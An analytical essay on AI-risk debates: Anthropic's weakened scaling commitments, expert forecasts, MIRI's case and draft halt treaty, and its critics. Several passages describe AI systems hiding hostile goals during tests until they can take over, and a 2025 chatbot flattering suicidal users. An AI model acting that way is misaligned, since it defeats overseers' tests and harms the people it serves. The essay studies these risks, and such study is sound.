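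For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm to show how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. They did this once for a world with no new measures against AI risks and once for a world where companies and governments take practical, cost-effective measures.

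| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | Chance with practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Competitive dynamics, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The study defines dangerous capabilities as abilities such as deception and hacking, and counts the harm whether it comes from malicious people, misaligned AI or an accident, so the tie doesn't mean that the experts feared racing as much as misalignment.

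The better comparison is between competitive dynamics and AI pursuing its own goals, which have almost the same estimated chance of causing a catastrophe. The margin of error for competitive dynamics alone runs from 12.0% to 21.6%, so the panel's estimates give no reason to rank either worry above the other. A $100 billion accident would count as a catastrophe, so these are also not estimates of the chance of AI takeover.

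Practical measures reduce the risk from competition slightly more than the risk from misalignment. The second scenario assumes that companies and governments make an effort, which institutional pessimists doubt, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that racing is the easier problem to fix.

The experts also rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals and 68 in competitive dynamics, so the two figures come from partly different groups. People who specialise in a risk may also worry about it more than others. When Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, neither racing nor misalignment was in the top five. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8%.

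The average of 17% may also describe the views of few people on the panel, because misalignment was one of the risks on which the experts disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcome. Some thought AI could not really have goals of its own, while others feared that a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe very quickly.

A single survey can't show a change over time, and this panel was much broader than the group of AI safety researchers. It included specialists in privacy, discrimination and the environment, and only nine of its members said they worked at frontier AI companies. The revisions between rounds show how experts responded to one another over a few weeks, not to the events of the previous two years. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise as AI advances. To test the three readings, a repeat would also have to question safety researchers separately about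 the difficulty of alignment and the conduct of developers.

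## Whether the labs' conduct was news or already expected

No survey measures how far safety researchers' opinion of the labs fell. But some of their predictions about the labs are on record, and these help show how much of the labs' conduct came as a surprise.

### How far an event should move a belief

An event is evidence for a view only if it was more likely on that view than on the rival one. Suppose that a lab breaks a safety commitment. With invented numbers, say this is 90% likely if labs yield to competition and 45% likely if they mostly don't, since even a lab under no pressure may find that it wrote a bad rule. Someone who was 30% sure that labs yield should now put the chance at

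$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.90}{0.30 \times 0.90 + 0.70 \times 0.45} \approx 46\%.$$

Someone who was already 90% sure should rise only to 95%. The broken commitment doubles the odds for both people, but doubling the odds adds few percentage points when the probability is already high. One researcher can therefore call the news a turning point while another finds it unremarkable, and both can be reasoning correctly.

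The 45% chance of broken commitments at labs that don't yield matters as much as the starting belief. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) attributes Anthropic's rewrite of its safety framework mainly to lessons learned from design flaws. If flaws like these raise that chance to 70%, the moderate's belief rises only from 30% to 36%.

Further broken commitments double the odds again, provided that they are independent of the first.

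| Starting belief that labs yield | After one broken commitment | After three independent ones |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 46% | 77% |
| 90% | 95% | 99% |

Several changes that follow from one decision at one company should count as one piece of evidence, and much of the record against the labs consists of related events like these. The dropped promise to pause, the narrower security standard and the missing threshold for entry-level research all come from Anthropic, and most of the critical resignations of 2024 came from OpenAI. The competitor clauses are better evidence because they appear at three different labs, but the labs were watching one another, and METR had suggested a clause of this kind to every developer in 2023.

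### What people wrote beforehand

The general worry predates these events. In 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He argued that the leading developers couldn't solve the problem by agreeing to hold back, because weaker ones would catch up. He also complained that some of the large projects were run by people who disdained all talk of safety. But most of the list concerned the technical problem, and he didn't predict in it whether safety-minded labs would keep their promises. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who disputed much of the list, agreed that year that the world might well respond unproductively even if everyone accepted the danger.

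Forecasts about the promises themselves start in autumn 2023, when the people promoting responsible scaling policies had fairly modest hopes for them. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) predicted that voluntary commitments would be "insufficient to adequately contain risks from AI". In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023), Christiano thought Anthropic's policy made a pause more likely if the company couldn't get protections ready quickly enough, but he didn't consider such policies a substitute for regulation.

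In *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023), Hubinger described a hopeful scenario in which responsible scaling policies (RSPs) stop labs from building larger models until they can understand the inner workings of the ones they have, so the labs move resources into that research. He presented this as only one way for things to go well, but "a pretty solid one".

Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (2023) that the framework allowed "overselling while underdelivering", and he expected it to do harm by default. Habryka debated the subject with Greenblatt in *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023). He thought that Anthropic's policy placed no real constraint on the company and that labs would avoid committing to anything that mattered. Anthropic had put off defining ASL-4, the level at which Greenblatt thought a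 model might escape human control, and Habryka called this an IOU.

Greenblatt gave about a 60% chance that Anthropic would work out tests and reasonably specific protections for that level within two years, assuming its models had not reached ASL-3 by then. Habryka roughly agreed, but he was frightened by the other 40%, in which people would have stopped criticising Anthropic because of a promise it never kept. So in 2023 Habryka, one of the policy's sharpest critics, thought Anthropic would more likely than not deliver on this point, a milder view than much of what critics wrote in 2026.

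Habryka and Hubinger also disagreed about whether the policy's security commitments would make Anthropic stop scaling up its models for a month or more. Hubinger had said there was a reasonable chance of a pause. In October 2023, Habryka posted the question on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money. The two would decide the outcome together, or named judges would if they disagreed. Traders put the probability of a pause at 21% in February 2025, 11% that October, and near zero by April 2026. One trader had asked what would happen if Anthropic simply dropped the commitments, so people had at least thought of the possibility. Habryka replied that the answer would be no unless any new commitments were at least as strong.

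The lack of a pause counts against Hubinger's forecast, but it reveals less about Anthropic's honesty than it seems to. Habryka argued in 2023 that the security rules were a checklist Anthropic could complete and then carry on, so a company that kept every promise might never have had to pause. Since no pause was likely whether or not Anthropic kept its promises, its absence should not change anyone's view of the company's honesty very much.

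Two later forecasts came closer to what happened. Greenblatt (2025), in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short*, judged that no company was likely to secure its models against the most capable states if it had to do so within four years. Thirteen months later, Anthropic stopped treating protection against state hackers as its own obligation. In November 2025, three months before the rewrite, Mikhail Samin published a post arguing that Anthropic would be untrustworthy unless its governance changed. By about then, drafts of the rewrite much like the final version were already circulating inside the company. Samin's public forecast was right, but he made it much closer to the event than the critics of 2023 made theirs.

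### Who claims to have known

Many people said they had expected the rewrite. I.M.J. McInnis, commenting on Karnofsky's post, wrote that it had been "completely obvious from day one" that incentives would force Anthropic to abandon things that were good for human survival. McInnis considered the weaker policy already "priced in". Yudkowsky asked people to notice that he had been "right to call it empty". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), awarded "Bayes points" to everyone who had said the commitments wouldn't hold.

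Claims like these need checking, because people who know how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Yudkowsky himself has written about this hindsight bias. One reader of Mowshowitz's post searched for a place where Yudkowsky had called the policy empty and found none. The closest results were general scepticism about Anthropic's research and public relations, and work from MIRI on why tests can't prove that a model is safe. The reader pointed out that a policy can be insufficient without being empty, just as one person's vegan diet does something about animal suffering but won't end it.

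Another reader replied that Yudkowsky had made several predictions of this kind at LessOnline, a 2024 gathering, in front of at least 30 people, including Anthropic staff. This is decent evidence that he foresaw the change, but it is less useful to anyone who wasn't there, because they can't check how confident he was or whether other predictions he made that day failed.

A second search for earlier warnings was no more successful. Anthropic had said that its capability thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had anticipated, and a commenter recalled people warning the company about this exact problem. When asked for examples, the commenter remembered having the thought but could not recall a specific public statement. The person who asked doubted that anyone had correctly predicted how the thresholds would fail.

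Habryka came fairly close in the 2023 dialogue, though. He objected that these policies made it sound as if people had "a great handle on when AGI will become dangerous", when it is extremely hard to tell whether a system is safe. Greenblatt answered that they did have a reasonable handle on it. Anthropic later could not show whether the biological risk was low or high, which fits Habryka's view better than Greenblatt's.

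Habryka recalls repeatedly telling Anthropic employees that they couldn't protect their models from state hackers, and that the company would change its security rule before it had to meet it. Karnofsky, one of the policy's designers, writes that in 2023 he too thought such protection was unachievable if very powerful AI came soon. He supported the goal anyway, expecting that people would "figure something out" if it came to that. Both men are describing their own past views, but Karnofsky has less to gain from his account because it makes the original policy look worse.

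Admissions of error are more convincing than claims of foresight. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, one commenter told Habryka that his perspective on these policies had "aged better than mine", and planned to write about having been wrong. The commenter was probably Greenblatt, who had argued the more hopeful side in 2023, but the comment as reproduced is unnamed. The commenter still rejected significant parts of what Habryka concluded from the episode. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, also counted himself among the staff who had, in hindsight, acted poorly at a time when the company made its commitments sound much more ironclad than they proved to be.

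Habryka and Karnofsky also came to the same news with different expectations. Karnofsky had hoped for much more political will to slow AI down. He pointed out that the first policies appeared when the prospects for strict regulation were near their peak, so anyone who extended the 2023 trend would have expected a very different 2026. Habryka replied that political will was close to his median expectation from 2023, "maybe a bit above". The weak response of governments therefore disappointed Karnofsky but was roughly what Habryka had expected, if he remembers his forecast correctly.

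### What went better than the pessimists expected

Yudkowsky asks people to judge his cynicism only by how things turn out, rather than calling him wrong whenever a lab makes a new promise. The rule is sensible, but it also means counting the promises that labs kept.

Anthropic kept part of the promise that worried Habryka. Hubinger points out that the company specified its ASL-4 thresholds and tested Claude Opus 4 against them before releasing it. The protections meant to accompany those thresholds stayed vague, so neither the outcome given 60% in the 2023 dialogue nor the one given 40% fully came true. Anthropic also activated its ASL-3 protections in 2025 without proof that its model was dangerous, a step that a company looking for excuses could have avoided.

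The policies influenced the law more than a critic who thought them empty would have predicted. Karnofsky observes that much of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close consists of requiring labs to have something like a responsible scaling policy. This falls far short of what Hubinger had in mind, because no law requires a lab to stop at a set level of danger. Hubinger now says that his case for the policies always depended on their becoming regulation, that this has become extremely unlikely, and that people should expect less from them.

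Mowshowitz harshly criticized the broken promise but gave Anthropic credit for standing by its position in a dispute with the US Department of War. He sees more hope in a lab taking a stand now than in one promising to do so later.

The events of late 2026 support that distinction. Another Manifold question was whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic would announce before 2026 that it was halting all training above a certain size, even briefly, for safety reasons. None did. Eleven months after the deadline, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although no published commitment required it to. That delay might have been enough for the question to resolve yes.

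Evidence of this kind should make the pessimist slightly less pessimistic. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a voluntary delay is 20% likely if labs yield to competition and 40% likely if they mostly don't. A delay then halves the odds that labs yield to competition, so the pessimist who had risen from 90% to 95% returns to 90%, and the moderate who had reached 46% returns to 30%. Real cases won't offset each other so exactly, and dropping a promise to pause indefinitely matters more than waiting six weeks. But someone who counts only the broken commitments, and not the precautions that put a lab at a disadvantage, will grow more pessimistic whatever the labs do.

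Technical progress surprised some of the critics more than the labs' conduct did, and left them less time than they expected to do anything about that conduct. Habryka would have liked to halt AI at roughly the level he now expects it to reach in early 2027. In 2024 he thought that level was more than three years away.

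## The objection that blaming the labs hides how hard alignment is

Some people think it hardly matters whether labs keep their promises, because nobody could safely build a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people at everything) with methods like today's. On this view, even accurate criticism of the labs could mislead people into thinking that a more careful lab would succeed.

### Why a careful lab would fail too

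Yudkowsky set out most of the argument in his 2022 list of reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) and Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* present it to a wider public.

The argument starts with training, in which developers adjust billions of numbers until an AI system behaves well, rather than writing down its goals. MIRI expects this to produce goals that only happen to lead to good behaviour during training. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes but left them with a taste for sugar and fat, which served their ancestors well and now leads them to junk food.

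Yudkowsky thinks alignment is solvable in principle. He wrote in 2022 that with a textbook from a century in the future, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He would have settled for an AI that could do one enormous, useful task with a less than 50% chance of killing a billion people, but he thought researchers were not on course for even that.

He also argued that the first serious attempt has to work. While an AI is too weak to take over, its developers can find and correct its faults. Once it is strong enough, a bad enough fault kills everyone. Tests on weaker systems may not reveal the fault, because a system that wants power has good reason to behave well until it can take over. MIRI compares such tests to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power.

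If both premises are true, a careful lab with a long lead would probably fail too. A page on the book's website, *Isn’t it smarter to rush ahead*, contrasts AI engineers with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who had a well-understood machine and safety manuals that they neglected. AI engineers have no such manual. It also wouldn't help for well-meaning people to get there first: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest."

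An example with invented numbers shows how little conduct would then matter. Suppose the chance of failure is 90% for careful developers, 95% for rushed ones and 99% for careless ones. The table combines these figures with the hypothetical researcher's earlier and later views of how carefully developers work.

| Level of care | Chance of failure | Earlier chance of this level | Later chance of this level |
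|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Rushed | 95% | 40% | 40% |
| Careless | 99% | 20% | 50% |
| Overall chance of failure | | 93.8% | 96.5% |

Taking the gloomier view of developers raises the estimated risk by less than 3 percentage points here, compared with 16.5 in the original example, where alignment was easier. Even if every developer became careful, the risk would fall only from 96.5% to 90%. A worldwide halt with a one-in-five chance of lasting until someone solved alignment would lower the risk from 96.5% to about 77%, assuming the solution removed the risk.

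In this example, however, careful developers succeed 10% of the time and careless ones only 1%. Anyone who can't bring about a halt therefore still has a strong reason to want careful developers, even though they would fail 90% of the time.

### The halt that MIRI proposes

MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% unless governments respond soon and aggressively. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, their colleagues Scher, Abecassis et al. (2025) drafted a treaty to show what that response could be.

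The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the size at which Biden's order required a report. Runs of between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. DeepSeek used about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for R1, so repeating that run would be illegal. People could keep using existing models, but anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

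The treaty would also ban research into better ways of training general AI. Scher and colleagues dislike this but think the limits would soon fail without it. They cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, the time before 10²² operations could achieve what 10²⁴ achieve today is

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 3} \approx 4.2 \text{ years,}$$

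after which developers could train such a model without anyone's approval. To enforce the research ban, governments would interview the researchers able to do this work, probably thousands or tens of thousands of people, and rely on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They would put sanctions on countries that broke the rules, and could go on to disrupt their projects by other means.

The halt could last decades. Conditions for ending it might include years of success in alignment research, agreement among experts that the field's methods work, and a single AI project under global monitoring.

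Plan A is also essentially an arms control deal between the United States and China, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. But MIRI's treaty would ban some of the research that Plan A would have developers publish.

Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist, that the treaty would give up some benefits of AI and the American lead, and that governments could abuse the monitoring. They also argue that a 10% chance of extinction would be enough to justify the treaty. People can therefore support MIRI's policy without sharing its estimate of how hard alignment is.

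### Whether human-level AI changes the odds

In his review of the book, *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Shlegeris was sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he thought the book gave almost no argument for going from this to the stronger claim in its title. In his view, superintelligence might be decades away. By then, less powerful AI might have been available for some time, and researchers would be much more used to their systems misbehaving in noticeably harmful ways. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that none of this would change the outcome, whereas Shlegeris thinks most safety work should aim to take advantage of these differences.

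Shlegeris and some of his colleagues had already argued about this with MIRI's side in a forum discussion of the institute's essay. One of MIRI's defenders compared AI to a baby dragon whose owners, however much they practice while it is small, must still guess correctly how it will behave once it can burn down their city. Slower growth, the defender argued, doesn't remove that leap. A critic replied that such a leap always carries some risk but that this doesn't make failure likely, just as a machine built in America usually works in Australia.

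The critic also pointed out that the level of ability at which AI systems start plotting against people may differ greatly from the level at which they could win. If they start plotting long before they could win, developers can catch weak systems doing it and test remedies. If they start long after, people will have extremely capable systems that aren't plotting and can help with alignment. The worst case is that the two levels are close together, or that AI improves so quickly that developers have little time between them. The speed of improvement depends partly on how hard the labs race.

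On this view, three years with roughly human-level AI would make a takeover about a third as likely. The critics were still worried, and one put the chance of a takeover at about 35%.

Aaron Scher, who worked on the treaty, replied to Shlegeris's review in the comments. The book compares the state of alignment research to alchemy, and Scher thought Shlegeris was in effect hoping to get from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. After some thought, Scher considered this plan "only moderately crazy". Scher and colleagues give two reasons for doubt. Early human-level systems may not be capable enough to solve the problem, while more capable ones would be more dangerous. Developers also may not be able to trust either kind, or to get useful work out of systems they don't trust. *IABIED paradigm confusion and overconfidence*, another critical review, rejects the comparison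 with alchemy because safety research has not failed as consistently as the alchemists did.

The hacking incidents of 2026 support part of each side's case. They were the kind of noticeable harm that Shlegeris expected before superintelligence, and developers could study them afterwards. But Anthropic had missed the problem in its pre-release checks, and studying reckless models gives developers little practice with the secretly hostile models that MIRI fears most.

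### Whether small improvements are worth having

Karnofsky disagrees with the pessimists about what small improvements can achieve, and he looks for ways to reduce the risk a little at a time. He writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he doesn't think in terms of a "logistic success curve", on which disaster is nearly certain unless safety measures become dramatically better than anyone is on track to make them.

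A logistic curve is S-shaped, so a safety measure that doubles the odds of success raises the probability of success only a little when that probability is near zero, and much more when it is near 50%.

| Chance of success without the measure | Chance of success with it | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 1 |
| 10% | 18% | 8 |
| 50% | 67% | 17 |

According to Wiblin, one of the hosts, Karnofsky said in a July 2025 interview that humanity was handling the arrival of AGI about as badly as possible, but he still gave roughly even odds of things going well if it stayed reckless. At those odds, a measure that requires little of a company can be very valuable if other companies copy it. 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* explains that he considers developing such measures one of the main ways a lab can reduce risk. Someone who starts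 from a 1% chance of success would naturally find the same measure hardly worth discussing.

Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that nearly all the difficulty lay in getting the chance that AI kills everyone below near-certainty, and that only slightly more effort would then probably bring it under 5%. He seems to expect the risk to barely move at first and then drop steeply. If he is right, most small improvements would achieve almost nothing, but one could make an enormous difference. Nobody knows when the steep drop would begin, so even a pessimist has some reason to keep making small improvements.

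### Why pessimists also need better institutions

The pessimists criticise the labs' conduct too. *Won’t the most reckless companies naturally be the most incompetent*, another page on the book's website, warns that cutting corners often makes a company more competitive. Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests for years, and two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people after managers played down a flaw they knew about, yet both are still giants. Yudkowsky and Soares add that even if today's methods could produce a safe superintelligence, an AI company would almost certainly bungle it. MIRI's leaders have also occasionally said that alignment might be fairly easy and people could still very well get it wrong, according to *MIRI’s communications strategy, with the public and with us*.

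Even MIRI's doubts about the science are partly doubts about institutions. MIRI thinks a well-funded crash programme to solve alignment would fail, and calls this "an organizational and bureaucratic problem, and not just a technical one". Whoever ran it would have to pick the few experts able to recognise a fatal flaw out of a crowd of people with strong incentives to oversell their own ideas. Those experts would then need the authority to reject every proposal if necessary. A better-run institution might therefore succeed where MIRI expects failure, though MIRI also thinks the work could take several generations.

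Labs also decide how much alignment research gets done. OpenAI, for example, reportedly turned down its Superalignment team's requests for chips. However hard the problem is, researchers are less likely to solve it without the computing power they need.

A halt depends even more on institutions. MIRI points out that cautious projects may stop voluntarily but can't make others stop, so governments would have to agree on a ban, enforce it and decide when to end it. *Alignment to evil*, a forum essay, warns that a halt might end with authoritarians taking over the project that was supposed to use the extra time to solve alignment. An aligned superintelligence would then serve them.

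What labs say in public can make a halt more or less likely. In the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, McInnis argued that companies can help create political will as well as respond to it, and that Amodei would do so if he said clearly that a pause was possible and desirable. Habryka wrote there that a short pause in the past few years would not have been useful in itself, but that he would have supported one, mainly because it would have made later pauses much more likely. On this reasoning, a broken promise to pause matters even to people who think the promise could never have made AI safe.

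The pessimists are still right that distrust of one lab can turn into too much trust in another. If MIRI is right, Leike and Sutskever changed only which lab would fail at alignment when they left OpenAI for other labs. Critics of the labs can avoid encouraging this trust by estimating how much risk would remain if the labs behaved well, as Greenblatt and Lifland do for Plan A.

### The view that institutions are the whole problem

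Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who is becoming a professor of public policy at Harvard, thinks the field pays too much attention to alignment. In June 2026 he told Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, that he put the chance of doom at 5% to 10% and expected alignment to be "sufficiently solvable in practice". He had gone further in a discussion of his 2025 post *Reframing AI safety as a neverending institutional challenge*, where he wrote that existing alignment methods were more likely than not already good enough.

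Casper cites three scandals as evidence. In 2025, an overly flattering version of ChatGPT sometimes encouraged suicidal users, and xAI's Grok praised Hitler. Around the end of that year, people used Grok to make fake nude pictures of others without their consent. Casper argues that by the end of 2023, researchers already understood the causes well enough to prevent all three. He expects that for every catastrophe that happens even though a well-meaning developer followed the best available practice, 10 or 100 will happen because someone didn't follow it or wanted to do harm.

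Casper also doubts that a careful leader's success would be enough to protect everyone else. OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022 with strong safeguards, and Casper has found no sign that any online community regularly used it for deepfakes. Stable Diffusion, a similar model that anyone could download, came out four months later, and its training data included a lot of pornography. Fake sexual images of real people have since become very easy to make. MIRI, by contrast, rejects the plan to build a lead because it thinks the leader would fail.

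He would even prefer less alignment research. Among powerful agents, he worries most about the companies and countries in charge of AI, and alignment makes AI systems better at doing what those companies and countries want. He would rather slow AI development tenfold by taxing the companies, making them liable for harm and restricting their resources, and he would welcome a treaty to pause it. He and MIRI both want to slow AI down, but for MIRI, the halt could safely end only after alignment research had made progress.

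The scandals are good evidence that labs neglect precautions they know about, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence, because in each case the company could correct its mistake afterwards. Casper expects people to get second chances and Shapira doesn't, which Shapira thought was their main disagreement. Casper agreed that he sees the world as more forgiving, but said that even a sudden takeover would probably begin with someone ignoring known safeguards.

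A commenter on Casper's post agreed that few catastrophes would begin with people following best practice, but thought that superintelligence would probably cause human extinction anyway. To avoid this, the commenter argued, people would have to either never build it or both invent good enough practices and make sure they were followed. The commenter added that some laboratories studying dangerous viruses use weaker containment than they should, but that this doesn't make inventing the strongest containment a waste of time. The commenter also denied that alignment researchers ignore institutions, saying that practically all of them now talk constantly about governance and races. Casper replied that he wanted alignment solutions to exist, but that the leading companies gave alignment more attention than its usefulness justified.

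### What evidence would separate these views

Labs could test the claim about first attempts by taking alignment methods that worked on one generation of models and applying them unchanged to a much stronger one. MIRI's argument implies that such methods will tend to fail as models become more capable. Shlegeris's hopes depend on many of them continuing to work, or on developers having time to notice and fix the failures.

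His hopes also depend on whether AI systems can do alignment research that people can trust. Researchers could test this by giving the systems problems whose answers they already know, keeping the answers secret, and counting the systems' mistakes and how many of them human reviewers catch. If reviewers missed many serious mistakes, three years of human-level AI would help much less than he thinks.

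Casper's ratio is a guess, but independent investigators could start to check it by recording whether the developer had followed the best practice known at the time of each serious incident. The hacking incidents would be hard to classify, because both poor isolation and unexpected behaviour by the models contributed to them. If incidents became common at labs that had taken every known precaution, that would be strong evidence against his view.

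None of these tests involves an AI that could take over, so a pessimist can accept good results and still expect the first superintelligence to be different. But good results over several generations of much stronger models should lower the pessimist's estimate of the risk somewhat. Bad results would be harder for the other side to explain away. If alignment methods kept failing at labs that applied them carefully and had time to fix them, better conduct and a few more months would probably not be enough, and the case for a long halt would be much stronger.
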